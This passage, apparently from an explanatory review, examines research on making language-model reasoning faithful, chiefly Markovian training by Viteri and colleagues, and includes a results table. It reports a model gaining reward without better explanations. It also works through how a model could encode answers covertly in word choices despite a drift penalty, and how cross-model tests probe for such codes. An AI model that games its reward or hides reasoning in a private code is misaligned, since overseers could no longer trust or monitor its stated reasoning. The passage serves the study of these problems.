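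Hase and Potts also generated more varied changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning, so the model earned the reward without its explanations improving. They limit such changes in the answers by also training the model to reproduce some of its existing answers to the altered questions. Training on hints did not help with the generated changes, or vice versa, and accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

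### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

A developer can also build the dependence into the model's task. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, let a model read a question and write a short piece of reasoning, then remove the question. The model has to answer from the reasoning alone. In their Markovian training, the reward is

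R = ln p(answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | reasoning₀)

where p₀ and reasoning₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model. A penalty also discourages the trained model's reasoning from drifting away from what the original would write.

Here the model is normally trained to answer without seeing the question, so the missing question isn't unfamiliar, and deliberately giving a bad answer would lower the reward. The model also can't use the question to work out the answer independently of the reasoning. The reasoning can still be redundant, but this isn't a problem because the reward doesn't depend on removing steps.

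The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before training, after Markovian training, and after the same training with the question left visible.

| Task | Before training (%) | Markovian (%) | Question visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
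| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The restriction lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a 13-point drop on MMLU. Reasoning on MMLU could be at most 150 tokens long, which may be too short to include everything needed to answer a question.

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning in ways that training had not included, such as deleting words or replacing characters. The Markovian model lost more accuracy than the other model on four of the five tasks, by 25 points on ARC-Challenge and 5 on GSM8K. They take this as evidence that the Markovian model relies more on its reasoning. But the other model could still read the intact question, so the set-up would produce this kind of difference even if the two models wrote identical reasoning.

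The model might also hide the answer in its choice of words. If a text has two places where either of two wordings is equally natural, those choices can encode one of four answers with a drift of 1.39 nats from the original model. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for this drift is 0.14. Moving from a blind guess among four answers to certainty raises the reward by 1.39 nats before the training software rescales it. Neither the penalty nor a limit of 50 to 150 tokens is therefore enough to prevent such a code.

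The cross-model test gives better evidence against a private code. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-2. As training progressed, the reasoning became more useful to all three as well as to Llama. GPT-2 is unlikely to decode a sophisticated private code, so much of the useful information must have been in ordinary language. A small part could still be hidden, but training puts little pressure on the model to hide it, because writing the answer openly earns the same reward.

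A model that writes the answer openly could have worked it out while reading the question, then added an explanation that played no part in finding it. The cross-model test would not detect this, because other models could read the answer too. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer.

Their results on ARC-Challenge fit this account. Cutting text from the start of the reasoning hurt the Markovian model by 44 points more than the model that could see the question, while cutting from the end hurt it by only 7 points more. This could happen if the model often names its answer first and explains it afterwards. On GSM8K the difference was 4 points for cuts from the start and 11 for cuts from the end, as one would expect if the model works towards a result. These figures are differences between two models, so checking where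 the answers appear in the reasoning would be more direct.
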